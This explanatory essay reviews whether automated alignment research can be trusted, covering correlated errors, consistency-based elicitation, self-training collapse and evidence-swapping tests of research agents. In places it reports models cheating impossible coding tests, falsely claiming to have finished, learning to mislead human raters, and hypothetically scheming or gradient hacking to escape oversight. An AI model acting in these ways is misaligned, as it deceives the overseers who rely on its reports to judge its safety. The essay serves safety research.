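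Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that this plan could fail because the research contains serious errors that nobody notices, so the assessment comes out favourable and the developer deploys the system. They set aside the possibility that the first agents were scheming after all and sabotaged the research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the successor, since people would then at least know that they had failed.

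How likely this is depends on the kind of task. In a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even though few people could define one precisely. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Asking more people then helps little, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

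An overall safety assessment requires at least two tasks that are hard to supervise. The first is interpreting the measurements. Researchers can't give a powerful system the opportunity to cause a catastrophe and see whether it takes it, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of the system's internal activity, and experiments on other models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how far these results apply to a different system in untested situations. The second task is combining many uncertain results into one probability.

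Smaller judgements enter much earlier, even in work that seems clear-cut. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour chooses which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Like the discarding rule in the battery example, such a choice can determine the conclusion without anyone noticing.

### Errors in single results and in their combination

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways an assessment can go wrong. The simpler one is that individual results are false. If agents learn to do research from human approval, and people systematically misjudge some of that research, the agents learn to produce work that people wrongly approve. Later human review is then a weak check, because reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the people whose approval trained the agents. The damage grows when agents both invent the measures of alignment and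 try to improve scores on them, since a hidden flaw in a measure affects every later study that uses it.

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the successor isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, a theory on which an AI assistant behaves as a human-like character it learned from its training text. If the theory is wrong, none of the ten papers provides good evidence.

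As an invented example, suppose the probability of scheming was 20 percent before the ten studies. A system that isn't scheming always gets a good result. A scheming one gets a good result half the time if the theory is right, and always if it is wrong. Someone who takes the theory for granted doubles the odds that the system isn't scheming with each paper, multiplying them by 1,024 in all, and concludes that the probability of scheming is 0.02 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, the probability is about 2.5 percent, a hundred times higher. Another thousand papers of the same kind could not bring it below 2.4 percent, because none of them would test the theory.

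Errors can be correlated because the agents share weights and training data, because the human reviewers share biases, or because the papers share methods. Some of these links are easy to see, for instance when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Others don't show up even in comparisons of two papers at a time. Suppose papers A and B are each wrong with probability one-half, independently of each other, and C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two papers then look independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent papers would be.

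The links can also change suddenly. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical strategy in which an AI system manipulates its own training to protect its goals. Many papers may reasonably rely on the assumption that current models can't do this, and their conclusions would all fail at once if a new model could. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but choosing them is another judgement that is hard to supervise.

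When people can list the sources of evidence, accounting for shared ones helps a great deal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with AI monitors that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a shared source. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4 percent at the same level of safety. The assumptions behind a research literature are much harder to list than the sources behind a payment.

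### Alignment techniques that fail together

The techniques that are supposed to make a system safe can also fail together. Many developers plan to use several at once, in the hope that at least one will work. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if they fail independently, but a 10 percent chance if they always fail together.

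Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current practice. They train a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on the answers of a weaker supervisor. All three have the same five weaknesses:

- AI capabilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps.
- The model starts to deceive its trainers early in development.
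- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- The model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, each technique makes up for most of the other's weaknesses, though both could fail if the model generalises dangerously.

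Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning, not by experiment, and they describe the analysis as highly exploratory. It isn't always consistent. In their table, they list iterated amplification, in which people divide a hard task among weaker AIs and use the results to train a stronger one, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. A table like this gives developers good reason not to multiply the failure rates of similar techniques, but it can't provide the correct combined rate because it doesn't measure how probable each condition is.

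### Whether AI errors are harder to find than human ones

Human researchers also misjudge proxies and overlook shared assumptions, so Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends on the further premise that errors will be harder to find in AI-generated research. They give five reasons for this premise, and the strength of the evidence varies a lot between them.

The best-supported reason is that training a model on human approval selects for errors that reviewers miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgements of a model's outputs before and after this training. The share of outputs that people misjudged rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent on question answering and from 31.3 to 45.7 percent on programming. People also became more likely to accept wrong outputs. When the researchers trained a model on a better reward, its wrong answers misled people far less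 often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. They showed AI raters answers with and without the reasoning behind them. For one small model, they looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters had accepted without the reasoning. Raters who also read the reasoning caught 72 percent of these errors after an early stage of the model's training, but 60 percent after a later stage that trained it towards preferred answers. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give reasoning that was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Nineteen students judged 84 percent of answers correctly without the reasoning and 81 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

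Selection can have this effect without any further training. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had one Claude model write short programs and another help to score them, then repeatedly kept the best two and asked for new versions. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs got high scores but failed a held-out test. These programs also merged ranges that don't touch, such as 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. The judge had praised the faulty line. When Gozel had the judge solve the task itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts and tended to make the same mistake.

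A smaller judge solved the task every time, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it. Gozel also had the judge write its own solution first and compare the programs with it. This eliminated the problem in the first task but made it worse in another, which the judge couldn't solve. Two of the four tasks showed no effect because the first programs were already correct. The tasks were small coding problems with known answers, but the experiment shows how selection can turn a judge's misconception into a consensus.

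*Pramana* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If each question had four possible answers and the models had picked among the wrong ones at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same family agreed more often, and the agreement persisted between companies whose training data overlapped. This supports the claim that AI models doing research would make correlated errors, but it doesn't show that their errors would be more correlated than those of human researchers, who also read the same papers and learn the same methods.

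There is less evidence that agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", which lets the model taking the test see what it is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. They also say that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test could reveal its purpose in ways that no reviewer would think to check. But strange errors can be easier to notice, and training on human approval would tend to remove the ones people notice. Whether many would remain is conjecture.

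Automating research may hide errors partly because it can produce more papers, and the number of pairs that might share a hidden assumption grows faster than the number of papers. Ten papers form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. Reviewers who have to read more in the same time are also likely to miss more errors. A developer could instead use the extra labour to test fewer claims more thoroughly.

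The remaining reason is that aligning a system far more capable than people may require arguments that no person can follow. This is a forecast about research that doesn't exist yet, though optimists share part of it. Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. But in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike expects many current methods to fail in the same way once people no longer understand what the models are doing.

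One could test the premise directly by giving alignment researchers faulty AI-written work and counting how many faults they find. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal for such a blind test, but its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form. The evidence that errors are harder to find therefore comes from arithmetic, quiz questions and short programs, where researchers know the right answers.

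### Whether later research would correct the errors

Science has often progressed despite poor judgement, because later work exposed the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light needed to travel through. Michelson and Morley failed to detect it in 1887, and physicists gave it up after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Correction has worked less well in psychology, where tests are less decisive and the large replication surveys came years after the original papers.

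If an assessment in alignment research is too optimistic, the developer deploys the system, and the first clear evidence of the error may be a catastrophe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between safe tests and direct ones. A developer who wants an AI to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally let it run a company. Each test is riskier and more informative than the one before, but the developer can usually try again after a failure. The direct test of an alignment method for a superhuman system is to deploy the system. Safer tests, such as asking experts whether the research looks good, may not measure what matters. Griffin's note is not independent support for the paper, because Griffin contributed substantially to the paper's core content.

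The claim is strongest for the final assessment of a system that could cause a catastrophe, and weaker for most of the research behind that assessment. For example, researchers can test a lie detector on a weak model they have trained to lie, and discard the detector if it fails. Developers may also get some warning if each system is only slightly more capable than the last, as the plan assumes. According to a comment on Griffin's note, AI progress has so far been rapid but continuous.

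Small steps are a poor safeguard against scheming in particular, because a scheming system has a reason to behave well until it can succeed. A long record of good behaviour would look the same whether or not the system was scheming, so an assessment that relied on it would be ungrounded. The disagreement depends on whether scheming would first appear in a system too weak to hide it, and on how much of what researchers learn from such systems would still apply to much more capable ones.

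### Objections to the argument

Critics can point out that human alignment research has the same faults. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and claim only that automation makes the faults worse. The objection still matters in practice, because if human researchers would overlook the same assumptions and test far fewer ideas, automated research could be the safer choice even if its errors are somewhat harder to find. The simulated laboratories that prospered by publishing false findings illustrate how approval shapes human research too.

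Leike's main reply is that researchers can already measure progress on many alignment problems. In automated auditing, for example, one AI tries to make a model misbehave and another judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably over six months in 2025. Chen, Wen and Kirchner likewise note in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that public benchmarks already measure failures such as deception and flattery. Leike adds that alignment researchers spend only a very small share of their time on judgements of taste, and that people will be able to understand the work of an AI researcher about as capable as they are.

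Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much alignment research consists of experiments and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Other parts are closer to philosophy or to forecasting the distant future, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

These replies are convincing for the experimental work but less so for the overall assessment, because an improved benchmark score does not show that the benchmark predicts how a more capable system will behave. Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect and admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. The share of time spent on judgement is also a poor measure of its importance, since deciding that a system is safe to deploy might take a week and matter more than a year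 of engineering. Leike suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times, but this would not remove an error that every replication repeats.

Current errors are often easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues concede. They cite company reports from April 2026 on impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. Models also often state bad intentions openly in their written reasoning. This is good reason not to assume that today's automated research is full of invisible errors. But researchers can count only the errors they catch, so a high count doesn't show how many they missed.

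Other critics expect readers to discount AI-written research. If people know that it contains errors but can't tell where, a million AI papers might change their minds no more than a few thousand human ones would. Much of the effort would then be wasted, but readers wouldn't become falsely confident. Readers who have no stake in the answer seem likely to discount the research this way, but a company that wants to release its next model has a motive to discount it too little.

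A deeper criticism is that the argument takes the framing of the problem for granted. Most of it concerns errors in answering a fixed question, whether the next system is scheming, and in combining the evidence about it. Some of the worst failures in other fields came from a question that nobody in the field thought to ask. Before 2008, banks priced mortgage-backed securities with a formula called the Gaussian copula. They estimated how often borrowers would default together from years in which house prices had mostly risen. The calculations were sound for those years, and testing them on held-out data would not have helped, because that data came from the same period.

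Another example comes from aviation, where some crews in the 1980s and 1990s flew working aircraft into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. Engineers had been checking whether the automation met its specification, but specialists in human factors, who study how people use machines, recognised that pilots could be mistaken about which mode the autopilot was in. This suggests that automated alignment research needs people or agents who can challenge its concepts and measures, preferably from outside the field. Bowkis and colleagues list steering research as a hard-to-supervise task and expect agents to propose new paradigms eventually, but they say much less about how anyone would notice that the existing paradigm was wrong.

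Alignment research may not have a settled paradigm. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* suggests finding out by training AI researchers on the field's existing work. If they did badly, either the models were too weak or the work was poor. Success would be just as hard to interpret, because people would judge the AI researchers by the field's own standards. The essay cites the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. Agents trained on the field's papers would similarly start with the field's existing assumptions, including any mistaken ones.

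## Experiments that train AI on consistency alone

Agents that inherit a field's mistakes could still correct them if comparing claims with one another were enough to find the truth. Researchers have tested this idea by training AI models with consistency as the only signal of truth. The test questions have known answers, which the researchers use only after training, to measure accuracy.

### Contrast-consistent search

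A language model may repeat a popular misconception even if it contains the information to answer correctly. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for this information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

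For each yes-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, they gave the model one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and recorded the activations for both. They then subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, to remove the effect of the word itself. A probe, which is a small formula applied to the activations, turns each text into a number between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is the number for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the number for the "No" text, training minimises the average of

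(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. It is zero only when at least one of the numbers is zero.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right an average of 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on the correct answers. To mislead a model called UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

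A perfectly consistent probe stays perfectly consistent if its "true" and "false" answers are swapped throughout, so the method's loss can't determine which is which. Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the correct answers and reported the better one, though they describe a way to avoid relying on the correct answers in principle.

### Other features that satisfy the same conditions

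The swap is only one of many possibilities. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS conditions perfectly. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and set p⁺ to 0 and p⁻ to 1 otherwise. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, the lowest possible value, for every question. The probe would never contradict itself, even though its answers would depend only on the number of letters.

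The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They prompted Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

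Real data rarely contain such an odd marker, but they often contain opinions. When the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of texts correctly unless the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed from the rest only in their random starting values, then gave the same wrong answer as Alice on new texts about companies. Two simpler unsupervised methods stayed accurate in this test.

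Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that later methods will have the same problem. Representing what different people and groups believe would probably help a model predict human writing, and a person's false beliefs can be as consistent as true ones. Further rules of logic would exclude a probe that detects the word "banana" but might not exclude one that detects Alice's opinion. They acknowledge that the probes in the film experiment may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

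### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, required more than logical consistency. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of claims as true or false and looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. It scores a set of labels by

U = α × P − I

where I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled true. P is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate it, the algorithm takes one claim, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to this claim's label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the logarithms. The number α sets the weight of predictability.

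Suppose there are four claims, in two contradictory pairs. If the labels match the truth and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, P is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. Random labels with a probability of 0.5 each give −2.77. But if every claim is labelled true, the pattern is so obvious that the model might give each label a probability of 0.95, for a P of −0.21. The term I is meant to exclude this solution, but it does not exclude labels that follow a widespread misconception. If the model can also predict those with a probability of 0.9, they score as high as the true ones.

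Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the existing ones.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives for that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the result if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount D, keep it with probability exp(−D/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
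5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking a claim that already has a label, so that early mistakes can be corrected.

Wen and colleagues then had Llama 3 models learn from the finished labels and compared the results with learning from reference labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Checking answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
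| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

The reference labels in the third row came from crowdworkers, and ICM outperformed them. People guessed the bloggers' gender correctly only 60 percent of the time, so consistency can also bring out abilities that human labellers lack. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another AI model scored this assistant about the same on average as one trained with human labels, but lower on maths and code.

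According to Wen and colleagues, ICM fails when the concept is not already salient to the model. They showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in the model linked the sun to a poem's quality.

### How much of the result came from coherence

Later work suggests that these tasks were easier than they looked. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed models a few examples with random labels before each question. This closed 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between giving models no examples and giving them many correctly labelled ones. The examples apparently helped by indicating the type of task. A simple procedure that used the model's own predictions as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83 to 100 percent of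 the gap.

They also found a leak in the second task, where the consistency rule grouped the answers to a question by their correct labels. For example, four cities offered as Europe's largest non-capital all had to receive the same label, so recognizing one obviously wrong city could be enough to label the other three as wrong. The 90.9 percent result was therefore not fully unsupervised. The leak probably doesn't explain most of it, because Wen and colleagues had found that accuracy on this task was only moderately worse without the rule.

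Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent, then collapsed to about 46 percent before the search finished. Someone with the correct answers could have stopped the search at the peak, but ICM is meant for cases where nobody has them. The simpler methods had a similar weakness. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 improved accuracy by about 10 points with correct labels, but with self-generated labels it mostly brought no further gain or led to a collapse to nearly chance.

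*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) then tested unsupervised methods on data where labels could track something other than accuracy. The tests included CCS and the method of reusing predictions, but not ICM. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On statements by politicians and other public statements, nearly every method produced labels that matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, even though the prompt had asked about accuracy.

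The methods also failed when tested on a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements. They should have been confident about the maths and undecided about the politics, but they gave both kinds of statement similarly extreme scores. A research agent with this fault would be about as confident on questions that have no settled answer as on settled ones.

### Training on majority votes

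Researchers have also used agreement as a reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on test questions without their answers, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer serves as the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model then produces new labels in the same way.

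The training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of easier problems. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. The model had started close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so its votes contained little information. Qwen3-8B started at 48.1 percent on the same questions and rose to 53.0 percent.

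Zuo and colleagues were surprised that training worked on the AIME, where the vote was initially right on only 37 percent of questions. They attribute this to "lucky hits", in which an answer gets the correct reward even though the vote is wrong. Suppose that out of 64 answers, ten agree on a wrong number, four are right and the other fifty are scattered wrong answers. The fifty correctly get no reward, so 78 percent of the rewards are accurate. In the experiment the figure was 92 percent. But this measure makes the method look better than it is, because in the example every answer that gets a reward is wrong.

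Part of the gain probably had little to do with voting. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 percent while its average answer shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens (pieces of words). Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have been cut off before finishing. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes that even random rewards improve some models. A rise in accuracy after training on votes is therefore weak evidence that the votes were informative.

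### Collapse into agreement

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in almost the same way, but for longer and on larger sets of problems. At first it improved as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and its accuracy on separate test problems roughly doubled. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 problems, mostly from competitions, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Since all its answers agreed, it earned the maximum reward.

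*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly but still gave "0" as its final answer, because "0" had become the answer its attempts agreed on.

Less extreme errors can grow in the same way. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most common answer drives its probability towards 1, whether or not it is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the rate. If p is the probability of the most common answer, a full round of training changes it to

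p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how far each round may move the model. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right answer 30 percent of the time, and k is 2. After five rounds it gives the wrong answer 96 percent of the time and the right one 2 percent of the time. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction.

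A larger vote makes this worse. If the other 30 percent of answers are scattered, the right answer wins about 29 percent of votes held among 8 attempts, 15 percent among 64, and fewer than one in 10,000 among 1,000. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. Chance variation between votes shrinks with more attempts, but the model's bias towards a wrong answer remains, and in general nobody can detect that bias without outside information.

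### When self-training helps

By 2026 researchers had largely stopped blaming collapse on poor settings. He and colleagues tuned five kinds of self-generated reward on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. Even with their most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the model for the probability of its whole answer made its answers too short, while rewarding low uncertainty made it repeat itself.

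They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. Training on six problems where the reward usually favoured a wrong answer still led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. But these were the same two it had learned to solve when trained on them directly, so they were favourable examples.

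Similar results come from other models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only a model specialised in mathematics remained stable during long training on majority votes, and it did so only on mathematics. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used the correct answers to remove or weaken the influence of questions where the majority vote was wrong. This greatly reduced the collapse in most cases, which is good evidence that wrong votes were a main cause.

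Small sets of questions are safer. With only the 30 problems of one AIME, the model soon settles on one answer to each problem, and the reward then stops changing the model. A large set keeps producing new disagreements, and the model can remove them all by giving every question the same answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* attributes collapse to such links between problems and derives a threshold for the size of the set. But in October, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still described it as unsettled when training without labels works.

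Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to stop training early, using correct answers for 1 percent of the problems to find when performance peaked. Another was to take all the votes from the original model, so that training could not change the labels. The third was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, where the model's votes are most often right. All three helped, but the first required an outside check, and the other two only limit how far the model can amplify its initial errors. They see more promise in rewards from outside the model, such as those based on running a program or testing a proposed integral numerically. Their preliminary experiment with such a reward showed steady improvement and no collapse.

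Together, the experiments suggest that training for consistency can draw out what a model already mostly gets right but can also amplify its errors. It works when the individual answers have some credibility of their own, which Huemer's theorem also requires. That credibility comes from earlier training on text by people who had observed the world. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which offers a theory of these methods, treats coherence as a way to choose between explanations that fit the available evidence equally well, and counts the whole training process as partly supervised.

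### From quiz questions to open research

Quiz questions are a favourable case for training on consistency because people had already answered most of them, or very similar ones, so the model had probably learned the relevant concepts from their writing. In open research, the model's most salient idea may be the field's current opinion, which could be what needs testing. The sun poems suggest what would happen if the truth depended on something the model had never connected with the question.

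Quiz answers are also easier to compare than research conclusions. A program can count how many attempts ended in "12", but it can't easily count how many papers reached the same conclusion for the same reason. Sets of quiz questions often contain equal numbers of true and false claims, whereas in research, false hypotheses may greatly outnumber true ones. Canavan and colleagues tested a similar imbalance by training probes on computer commands that were almost all harmless, and these probes were poor at recognising malicious commands. With a larger model, a probe trained on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers did better, even though that task is unrelated to computer security.

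Because the researchers knew the answers, they could see accuracy fall while the reward rose, and could identify the step at which training should have stopped. Canavan and colleagues warn that without known answers, such a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. Anyone would notice if a model answered "0" to everything, but not if it had become 96 percent sure of a plausible wrong answer.

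In other respects, the experiments put models in less favorable conditions than real research does. Most of the models were small by 2026 standards, and stronger ones start with more accurate beliefs. The majority-vote experiments also retrained the model on its own output hundreds of times, while a research pipeline may use a model that isn't retrained. Most importantly, research agents can run experiments, so they don't have to rely on consistency alone. Whether this helps depends on how much the results change their conclusions.

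## Experiments that change the evidence given to AI agents

To measure almost directly whether an agent's conclusions are grounded in its evidence, researchers can change the data, run the same agent again and see whether its answer changes.

### Withdrawn and reversed evidence

The most thorough of these experiments uses BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about published studies that measured the activity of genes in single cells. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, looked for questions that a simple statistic could answer from the supplied data, and found 22 among 193. In four of these the data didn't support the benchmark's official answer, which left 18. For each question they made three altered versions of the data:

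- Intact evidence: they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the samples, which should not affect the answer.
- Withdrawn evidence: they deleted the gene in question, removed the comparison group or made the candidate groups equal.
- Reversed evidence: they made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the measurements of two genes.

They recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also rewrote all the files in a uniform format, because in an early trial an agent had discovered a swap from a file name left inside the compressed data.

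Let a(E), a(W) and a(F) be the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, c the correct answer and c′ the option that the reversed data support. Evidence-grounded accuracy is the probability that

a(E) = c, and a(W) ≠ c or the agent says that the data can't decide, and a(F) = c′

An agent that knew the answer beforehand can still get full marks, as long as it responds to both changes.

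| Agent | Score with data | Score without data | Score kept after withdrawal | Followed reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
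| Biomni, running Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 72% | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude models averaged 95 percent accuracy with the data and 83 percent when they saw only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41 percent. Random variation explains little of this gap, because answers stayed the same 98 percent of the time when the evidence was intact.

Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after evidence was withdrawn, without saying that any was missing. When Zhang and Li required agents to say explicitly that evidence was missing, all the agents scored between 17 and 28 percent. Eighteen questions are too few to rank six agents, but every agent lost more than a third of its accuracy.

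One question asked which gene a study had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct option was PECAM1, and all 16 runs chose it on the original data. Zhang and Li then deleted PECAM1 from the data, and all 16 runs still chose it. Opus noted that PECAM1 was missing and called it "the only option left". Only the three Haiku runs stated that the question couldn't be answered from the data. When Zhang and Li instead swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, five runs switched to PAX7 and 11 kept PECAM1. Only three of the 16 runs, all by Haiku, were evidence-grounded.

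This example is a little unfair to the agents. The question is what a team of researchers did, and editing a file doesn't change that. The other three options are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent could rule them out. But the example does undermine the benchmark. All 16 runs got full marks after the deletion, and after the swap only the eleven that ignored the swap did.

The multiple-choice format also caused some of the failures. In 35 percent of runs, agents said that the withdrawn data were insufficient to answer the question, but in most of these they gave the original answer anyway because they had to choose an option. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57 percent of withdrawal runs and never on the original data. The score they kept after a withdrawal fell from 77 to 31 percent.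 The new option helped less with reversed data, where they still scored 21 percent for the original answer, down from 30 percent.

### Why a single run can't certify grounding

Zhang and Li prove that grading an agent's run on the original data alone can't certify that its answer is grounded. For any record of a run, including the code, the output and the final answer, two different agents could produce exactly that record from the original data. If the evidence is then reversed, one agent might switch to the newly supported answer while the other keeps its old one, in which case only the first agent's answer is grounded. Someone who grades only the original run must give both agents the same grade because their records are identical.

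The proof also holds for a thousand runs on the same data. The records can still be useful, because an agent that admits to guessing gives a good reason to doubt its answer. But Opus's work on the original tendon data looked like a careful analyst's, and Opus kept its answer through both edits. The experiment has the same limit, since an agent could respond to the edits that researchers try but ignore others.

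AI judges did no better than the benchmark's own scoring. Zhang and Li showed Opus 5.5 the question, the official answer and a shortened record of each run, without mentioning that they had edited some of the data. When the evidence was reversed, Opus scored a run that followed it above one that did not in only 12 percent of cases. GPT-5.6-Sol showed almost the same bias. Zhang and Li then told the judges that matching the official answer was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its conclusion. The figure rose to 83 percent for Opus and 73 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol. So AI judges can reward grounded work, but the usual instruction to compare answers with a key leads them to reward ungrounded work instead.

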